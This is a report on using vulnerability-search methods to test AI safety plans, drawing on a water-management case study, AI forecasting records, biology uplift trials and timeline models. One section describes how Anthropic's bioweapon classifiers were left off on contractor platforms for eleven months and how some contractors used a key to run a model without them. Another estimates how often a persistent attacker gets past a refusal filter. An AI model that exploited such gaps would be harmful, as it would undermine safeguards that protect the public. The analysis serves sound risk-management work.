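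The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the kth root of the number of runs, where k is the number of inputs, should be at least 1.5 to 3. With 8 inputs, the minimum is therefore between 26 and 6,561 runs. With 20 inputs, it is between about 3,300 and 3.5 billion. Analysts with many inputs have to choose which ones to vary, so they must judge what matters before the search as well as after it.

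### The Inland Empire's water plan

In the mid-2000s, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected to supply up to 300,000 more by 2025. It got a little over half of its water from the ground, about a third from imports and 1% from recycling. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycle about 70,000 acre-feet (86 million cubic metres) of water a year, more than six times as much as before. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not tested it against a different climate. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the agency and RAND's researchers ran that test.

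They adapted a standard simulation of water supply and demand to the region. In projections from 21 global climate models, summers were 0.1°C to 2°C warmer by 2030, and changes in winter precipitation ranged from a 20% fall to a 10% rise, with a fall more likely. Climate scientists used these projections to generate hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather.

*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) describes how the team first wrote four scenarios by hand. They combined two climates, one slightly wetter and one hotter and drier, with two assumptions about whether the agency would meet its recycling and groundwater goals. In the wetter climate, there were no shortages whether or not the agency met its goals. In the drier climate, there were shortages in 19% of years if it met them and 42% if it missed them. This seemed to show that the agency should concentrate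 on meeting its goals.

The researchers then ran the plan through 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. They varied the climate, the agency's progress towards its goals, the behaviour of the groundwater basin, urban development and costs. They measured success by the plan's total cost over 35 years, including extra imported water bought in droughts at about 2.5 times the usual price. The plan failed if it cost more than $3.75 billion, 20% more than it would cost if all the agency's assumptions held. It failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. In one of these, the agency spent $3.4 billion on supply and another $1.9 billion on shortages.

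When the researchers searched for what the expensive runs had in common, they found three conditions that had to occur together:

- a large fall in precipitation
- a strong effect of climate change on imported water
- a reduction in the amount of water seeping naturally into the groundwater basin

According to Lempert, these three conditions explained 70% of the failures, or about 84 of the 120. The handwritten scenarios had included only the first. The team had treated failure to meet the agency's own goals as one of the two main uncertainties in those scenarios, but it was not among the three conditions. This is good evidence that a search can find combinations people would not have thought to write down. With only 200 runs, though, the exact limits of the box were probably less reliable than the choice of conditions.

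The agency then compared nine strategies across the same futures. It could leave the plan alone, strengthen it immediately in one of four ways, or let it change over time. Under the flexible strategies, it would regularly check its supply reserve, which is the water available minus the water people needed. If the five-year average fell below a set level, it would invest in efficiency and capture more storm water. Adding only this trigger to the existing plan cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30. Making every improvement immediately eliminated nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out.

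The agency decided to spend more on efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later if necessary. It expected many local measures to be cheaper than imported water, so early action would save money as well as reduce risk, though RAND warned that moving too fast could use up staff time and political goodwill. AI developers will seldom save money by acting early, because most safeguards add costs and delay releases.

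The researchers also surveyed the managers, local politicians and residents who attended their workshops. Participants agreed strongly that the search results were useful for planning, but only somewhat that the handwritten scenarios were. They strongly disagreed that the search was easy to explain to decision-makers. They rated the two methods equally on whether they provided information about how to improve the plan. This counts slightly against the claim that searches are better at showing planners what to repair, although Lempert reports that the search prompted discussion of flexible strategies.

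After the final workshop, 40% of participants thought that bad outcomes from climate change were more likely for the agency than they had thought before. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because they had learned how a drier climate would affect their water supply. But people can misread a failure count as a probability, much as they can misread the scenarios in climate research. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 runs does not therefore have a 60% chance of failure, especially when every run assumes that precipitation will decline.

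Water planners have kept using the method on a larger scale. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested the management of the Colorado River against 23,508 futures in their 2012 Basin Study. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water* (Miro, 2022) reports that a district neighbouring the Inland Empire did the same with 1,872 futures and identified warning signs that demand might exceed supply.

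### Decision scaling

Every plan fails under some conditions, so planners still need to decide which failures are worth preventing. In decision scaling, they use probability only for this last step. In the Boston reservoir study, for example, Brown and colleagues mapped the climates in which the system would fail before they needed to ask how likely those climates were.

The procedure works best when two or three conditions determine the result, because people can then see the whole map at once. Robust Decision Making suits problems with many inputs, where it isn't obvious how to draw such a map. In both cases, the most laborious part of the work doesn't have to be redone when the forecast changes. If new research suggests a drier future, the planners keep their map and change only the probabilities they apply to it. That would be useful in AI, where forecasts can change within months.

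To apply the last step to the invented safety plan, suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that the ability will arrive within 10.6 months and a 10% chance that the evaluations will miss it for more than a month. Another puts these chances at 40% and 50%. If the two events are independent, the chance of ending up in the box is 0.5% for the first forecaster and 20% for the second. If a monthly check costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of ending up in the box is above 0.2%, so both forecasters should want it.

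The two events are probably not independent. A sudden jump in ability might leave evaluations out of date, so the true chance of both happening is probably higher than the product. The search still requires this kind of judgement, but narrows it to the single question of how likely the ability is to arrive early and go unnoticed.

Analysts similarly used the results for the Colorado River to work out that the options under consideration would probably be inadequate if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%. The region would then need more drastic changes, such as new water markets or pricing. Someone who put the chance at 10% and someone who put it at 50% would still disagree about what to do, but they would know which estimate to argue about.

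Planners can go wrong at the last step if they treat a count of forecasts as a probability. If six out of thirty climate models project conditions on the failing side of the map, that does not mean the chance of failure is 20%, because the models share assumptions and are not a random sample. The designers of RCP8.5 had the same difficulty with percentiles.

### Info-gap theory and the best guess

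The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory as another way to judge plans without probabilities. The planner starts from a best guess about future conditions and asks how wrong it could be before the plan fails. If f(x, s) is again the performance of plan x in scenario s, then:

robustness of x = the largest α for which f(x, s) meets the pass mark in every scenario within distance α of the best guess

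Suppose the developer's best guess is that the dangerous ability will arrive in 15 months. Its safeguards will take 12 months, and to be cautious it assumes that the evaluations will miss the ability for 5 months. Exposure then exceeds a month if the ability arrives in less than 11 months, so the plan can tolerate an arrival up to 4 months earlier than the best guess. Starting on the safeguards 3 months earlier raises this margin to 7 months. The second plan is more robust, and the developer can establish this without estimating how likely an error of either size is.

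The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory explores only the area around the best guess. The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the guess may be badly wrong, yet a plan's score depends entirely on the failure nearest to that guess. For example, one plan might work only if the ability arrives in 10 to 20 months, while another fails only if it arrives during a two-week changeover of security systems about 18.5 months from now. Most people would choose the second plan, but info-gap theory favours the first, because its nearest failure is 5 months from the best guess of 15 months and the second plan's is only 3.5 months away.

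Sniedovich also argues that the rule is a version of maximin applied to a small neighbourhood around the guess, since a plan has to pass in the worst scenario within each distance α. Defenders reply that α has no upper limit, so the analysis can extend as far from the guess as the plan keeps passing, and that planners usually have some reason for their guess. But the analysis still stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond it affects the score.

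The objection seems decisive for AI timelines, because people disagree about the best guess itself. It matters less when the guess has a solid basis, as with an estimate of how long a familiar security system takes to install. A search across wide ranges doesn't depend on a central guess, but it does depend on where the analyst sets the ends of each range. It misses any future outside those ranges, just as info-gap theory misses futures far from its best guess.

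### Applying the method to AI

Mengesha makes the most direct case for using Robust Decision Making on AI safety plans. Mengesha argues that the plans are already good at "local gating", which means using evaluations, thresholds and promises to hold a model back to decide what a single company releases. They adapt less well to events outside the company or to problems that cross categories. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety controls in a biology laboratory, which would be partly a cyber risk and partly a biological one. Running a plan through hundreds of futures could expose such weaknesses before a crisis did. Mengesha would then collect organisations' planned responses in a public registry.

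There is little evidence that searching for the conditions in which a plan fails would work for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. The unsolved problems they identify include how to make risk models comprehensive and how to combine evaluations, incident reports and data on real use in one risk model. They also note that current evaluations mostly examine AI models in isolation, which makes it hard to infer what will happen once people and other AI systems interact with them.

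A search needs a model that connects conditions to results, and it is unclear whether anyone can build a good enough one for AI. The water agency could adapt existing software that represented real pipes and rainfall, but the formula in the invented example is much cruder. It may still help show that two problems are dangerous only in combination, but its failure counts are unreliable.

### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards

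Even a good model can miss a failure if its builders take something for granted. In the invented example, they assume that exposure ends on the day the safeguards are ready. At Anthropic, safeguards were ready but switched off, and the model would never produce that outcome, however many times it was run.

The company uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block any that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web explains that a software flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached anyone who might have noticed the problem.

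About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated weapon-makers in Anthropic's threat models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

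Anthropic later had one of its models check every message people sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. These findings are reassuring about this incident but are little evidence about the plan, which had depended on a missing safeguard for eleven months.

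The February Risk Report appeared while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since written that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Neither of the other two approaches would have helped much. A worst-case test might have included a stronger attacker, and a probability estimate the chance of someone getting past the classifiers, but both would normally have assumed that the classifiers were on.

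Assumption-Based Planning, an older RAND method that Robust Decision Making borrows from, is aimed at this kind of mistake. RAND developed it to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list every assumption behind the written plan, including the unstated ones. They then pick out the load-bearing assumptions, those that would cause the plan to fail if they were wrong, and ask which of these could plausibly turn out to be wrong during the life of the plan.

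For each assumption that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail, planners can take shaping actions to make failure less likely, take hedging actions to limit the damage if it does fail, and set triggers to warn them that it is failing. This method doesn't require simulation, so it is easier to apply to AI than a full vulnerability search.

Anthropic's plan rested on the assumption that the classifiers ran on all traffic from people it had no reason to trust. This assumption was clearly load-bearing, and it was vulnerable because a single flag could make it false. As a shaping action, Anthropic could have separated the flag's two functions, so that nobody could turn off the blocking without leaving a record. As a hedge, it could have required stricter screening of contractors. As a trigger, it could have sent a forbidden test question through every route into its models once a week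 and raised an alarm if any model answered. If that test had included the contractor platforms, it would probably have exposed the gap within days.

This is easy to see in hindsight. To write down the assumption in advance, somebody would have had to ask which traffic the classifiers covered and remember that the contractor platforms existed. Assumption-Based Planning makes people ask such questions, but it can't guarantee they will think of the right ones. Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

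The two methods are probably most useful together. Planners could start with the list of assumptions and turn the vulnerable ones into inputs for the search. In the invented example, they would add the share of traffic that the safeguards actually cover, with a range extending below 100%. The search could then show how far coverage could fall before the plan failed, and whether that depended on how quickly the ability arrived.

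It would also help to have outsiders draw up the list, because the people who wrote a plan will find it hard to notice what they took for granted. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

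## How far can probabilities of AI catastrophe be trusted?

Planners who search for failures still need probabilities at the end, when they decide which failures are worth preventing. How far they can trust a probability depends on what it describes. A forecast that a model will reach a certain test score by December can be checked in January. Estimates of how much harm an ability would do are harder to check, though experiments can test parts of them. A probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century may go unchecked until the century is nearly over.

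### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasters do well on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. It found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but that forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

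AI progress has been one of the harder subjects to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI went on to achieve, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were most surprised by AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

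The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so general doubt about new technology doesn't explain these errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

Later forecasts have been closer on some tests and badly wrong on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, made for 2025 around the start of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters every month. The table combines results from the 2025 survey with two LEAP results, from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters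 Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecasters | What they predicted | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | Hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 survey | Hacking puzzles (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
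| 2025 survey | Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Hard programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result looks worse than it was because that quarter's test had only 15 problems, so solving five gave a score of 33%. Still, the experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

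The 2025 survey also included a question relevant to safety plans. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The outcome also depended on OpenAI's own classification, so the question tested whether respondents could predict the company's judgement rather than a change in the actual danger.

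Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, until about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. As late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In September OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several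 years.

Todd, who sits on the panel, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when on these tests it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

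The errors run in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as it described. They later revised this to about 75%. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

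These results are less independent than they look, because most of the questions depend on the same trend. One unexpectedly fast year can make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. Some of the specialists Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. Even so, a developer that expects a dangerous ability in 18 months should test its plan against a much earlier date, since outside forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

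The EU Code of Practice lets AI providers pool their forecasts of when they will have models in a higher risk tier. Pooling helped in the 2022 tournament, where the median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend, because pooling cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Providers have the advantage of seeing their own unreleased models, but they may also have a reason to give late dates if an early one would raise awkward questions about whether their safeguards will be ready.

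### Estimates of harm once the ability exists

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

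Most participants expected models to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who stood by both answers would have had to raise their estimate of the risk as much as fivefold, without learning anything new about would-be attackers. An error about timing can make an estimate of harm badly out of date, even if the expert was right about how AI capability affects the risk.

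A conditional estimate also differs from a causal one, as Alexander illustrates with elections. If a bad economy helps the opposition win, the economy may well be bad after the opposition takes office, but that doesn't mean the opposition caused it. Similarly, a world in which AI matches virologists may also have cheaper laboratory equipment and better design software. These could account for some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, and safeguards on AI models would not remove that part. Developers will probably be tempted to ask AI for such estimates, since specialised AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones.

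Trials provide some direct evidence of how much AI helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

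Making a weapon also takes practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls skill in carrying out complex procedures one of the main barriers for novices, and describes a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

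The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Either way, the benefit was probably much smaller than on the computer-based problems. An estimate of harm based on written tests alone could therefore be far too high. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones could have a larger effect.

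Superforecasters predicted this trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. Researchers can repeat the trial with each new generation of models, but how much novices' success in the trial would change the probability of an outbreak is still a guess.

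Without trials of this kind, estimates of harm can spread very widely, as Anthropic's did for new biological weapons and SaferAI's for ransomware.

The record of incidents will not settle these disagreements soon. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The first expert's estimate implies a 97% chance of a decade without one, and the second's implies 86%, so such a decade would only slightly favour the lower estimate. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and the risk would not stay constant for nearly that long.

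Smaller and more frequent harms are easier to count, if someone has set up a way to count them. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that let researchers measure drugs' side effects. If a new drug damages the liver, doctors know what to look for and where to record it. AI has few equivalents, though regulators have begun to discuss them. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories of the EU Code, the European Commission's AI Office considered how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

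### Overall probabilities of catastrophe

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their answers were about 2% and 12%. The participants had spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their views barely converged.

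In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics, so the worried group's median was still more than 160 times higher. The organisers had picked people with opposing views, so this gap exaggerates the spread among experts in general, but its persistence suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from one side having missed an argument.

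The forecasting record gives little guidance on which group to trust. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that occurred, and they also saw more danger. But someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it. In the 2025 survey, three-quarters of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their accurate forecasts of AI's scores on mathematics tests don't make that estimate much more credible.

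An overall probability also has to include events nobody has thought of, a problem Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce. A person can still say "5%" and bet accordingly, but a critic can't examine the part of that 5% that comes from events nobody has described.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). One of their main examples was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had produced arguments that the chance was minute. Ord and colleagues replied that such an estimate applies only if the argument behind it is sound, and that scientific arguments sometimes contain mistakes in the theory, the model or the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,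 then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the original estimate. Refining the argument so that it gives 1 in a trillion would change the total by almost nothing. To lower the total, the physicists would have to make a mistake less likely, for example by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

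Allowing for the chance of being fundamentally wrong changes low estimates of AI risk proportionally far more than high ones. A sceptic from the 2023 project might put the risk at 0.12% but accept a 5% chance of being fundamentally wrong, in which case the worried group's 20% would be about right. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 1.1%, roughly nine times the original. If a worried participant accepts a 5% chance that the sceptics are right, the estimate falls only from 20% to about 19%.

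A sceptic could fairly answer that the 0.12% already allows for being wrong. There is no obvious way to estimate the risk if an argument fails, since a flawed argument may have a true conclusion. If that estimate can be anything, people can use the formula to make any remote danger look serious. The collider and AI also differ in how much is known about what would happen if the safety argument failed. Still, the formula is a good reason to distrust a developer's very low risk estimate when that estimate depends on safeguards working as described. Safeguards failed in this way at Anthropic, whose contractor platforms had no filters for eleven months.

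### Decisions that the estimates can support

A planner can use a poor estimate if the decision would be the same across its whole range. In the 2025 biological-risk study, the median expert thought that stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this would save 1,100 lives a year on average. At $10 million a life, the measures would be worth up to $11 billion a year. Even if the experts had overstated the benefit tenfold, the measures would be worth up to $1.1 billion a year, so a programme costing $200 million would pass the break-even test either way.

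Even the overall probabilities can sometimes support a decision. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. A safeguard that removed one-thousandth of that risk would save 9,600 lives on average, so the sceptics should want it too if it is reasonably cheap. The two groups would have much more trouble agreeing on a long pause in AI development. A pause would be very expensive and could cost lives by delaying medical advances, so it could easily be worthwhile if the risk is 20% but a mistake if it is 0.12%.

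Estimates can also support rough rankings of threats when the gaps are large and the same people made the estimates using the same method. The median expert estimated a fivefold increase in biological risk, which is a reason to give the virology threshold priority over a threat that the same experts think AI would hardly change. A twofold difference between the probabilities of two threats doesn't justify ranking them. Comparing one company's estimate for weapons with another's for sabotage is even riskier, because the difference may come from who made the estimates.

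Repeating Active Site's trial with each major generation of models, and recording forecasts beforehand, would give better evidence about harm. If experts learned to predict how much AI helps in a laboratory, developers would have a reason to trust the experts' estimates for models that don't exist yet. Forecasters could also predict less severe events that should become more common if the danger is growing, such as serious attempts to get weapons advice from AI. These events happen often enough to test the forecasts against, though only the companies can see most of them.

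The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The answer will be better evidence of which group understands the pace of AI progress than of which is right about extinction. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk, but found few that would change either side's view much.

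## Is there a model of AI development good enough to search?

A vulnerability search runs a plan through a simulation model, so its results can be no better than the model. River planners can test their model by feeding in rainfall from years that its builders did not use to calibrate it, then comparing the flows it calculates with the flows that gauges recorded. If these agree in both wet and dry years, the planners have some reason to trust the model in a climate drier than any on record.

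Reed warns in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that analysts often tacitly assume their river model is credible, even though it may have to represent laws, dams and competing users as well as rain.

An equivalent test for a safety plan might start from the conditions of January 2025. The model would calculate when a developer's AI would cross each threshold, when evaluators would notice and when the safeguards would be working, and analysts would compare these dates with what happened. They would have very little data to compare, because only a handful of AI models have crossed a published threshold, whereas a gauge supplies thousands of readings. AI development is also changing in a way that the flow of rain off a hillside has not since 1950, because AI now does research work that people were doing two years ago.

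A model that is too poor for forecasting can still be good enough to search, as RAND's researchers decided after the argument over the Falklands. The model has to include the ways the plan could fail, and the analyst has to vary each input across a range that contains its true value.

### Five inputs

A simple simulation of a safety plan needs at least five inputs: the pace of AI progress, the delay before evaluators detect a new ability, the strength of the safeguards, the skill of attackers, and the developer's lead over its rivals.

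Pace is the input with the best data, but even it needs a wide range. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, during which it saw internal data and interviewed staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on an internal index of test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is almost three years' progress in one at the earlier pace.

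Analysts can estimate a developer's lead over its rivals by comparing public models. In August the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cited an analysis that put Chinese developers about seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A safety plan depends more on the gap between unreleased models, but each developer can see only its own.

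Developers could measure the detection delay by testing their older models with newer prompting methods to find out when an ability first appeared, then comparing that date with the date their evaluators reported it. A dozen such comparisons would give the simulation a defensible range for the delay.

A simulation needs the chance that a persistent attacker gets past a developer's safeguards over several months. Developers do test their safeguards, but the scores don't directly give that chance. Astra's refusal rate, for example, was 91.5%. If an attacker made ten attempts, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI had further safeguards behind the refusals. It could also be higher, because attackers learn from failure.

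Attackers' skill is the hardest to measure. Researchers can recruit novices for a trial, as Active Site did, but not a terrorist cell or a state's hacking team. Attackers also choose where to attack after seeing the defences, so their chance of success depends partly on the safety plan. An analyst would have to rely on expert estimates, as SaferAI did, or use a range of skill levels wide enough to include almost anyone.

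### Models of AI progress

The best-known quantitative models deal mainly with the first input. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI speeds up AI research. In the first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called "research taste", until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a range of dates. The group says that only some of the inputs rest on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses".

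The model originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, and one of those guesses sets whether each doubling of that length takes more or less time than the last. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings and the next will take five months. If every doubling takes five months, the ten will take 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they will take about 33 months, and if each takes 10% more, about 80. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one guess could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

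METR's alternative has eight inputs instead of 33. It assumes that human work is the bottleneck, so if AI can do a share f of research tasks:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people can put all their time into the other half and finish it twice as fast. At 90%, the speed-up is tenfold. METR guessed that AI did between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and in the median run of its model, the share reaches 99% in 2032.

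The date depends mostly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to become to raise f from 50% to 73%. METR's range for the second input is about 4.5 to 67 times. METR would like to test the model against the past but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

Forecasters can also get very different dates from the same model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each chose their own inputs for the AI Futures Model, then adjusted the results for things it leaves out. The table gives their August forecasts of when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

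| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Their early dates are within five months of one another, though their late dates differ by 40 years. The agreement on early dates looks reassuring for anyone testing a safety plan, since early arrival is usually the dangerous case.

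The model then turned out to have underestimated the chance of fast progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's extra speed. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November. They now think AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

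This was a serious error for a forecast, but it would have harmed a search less. Of 1,000 runs drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, up to 40 would have been at least that fast. Forty runs are enough for an analyst to discover that a plan fails at that pace, but too few to pinpoint the pace at which it starts to fail.

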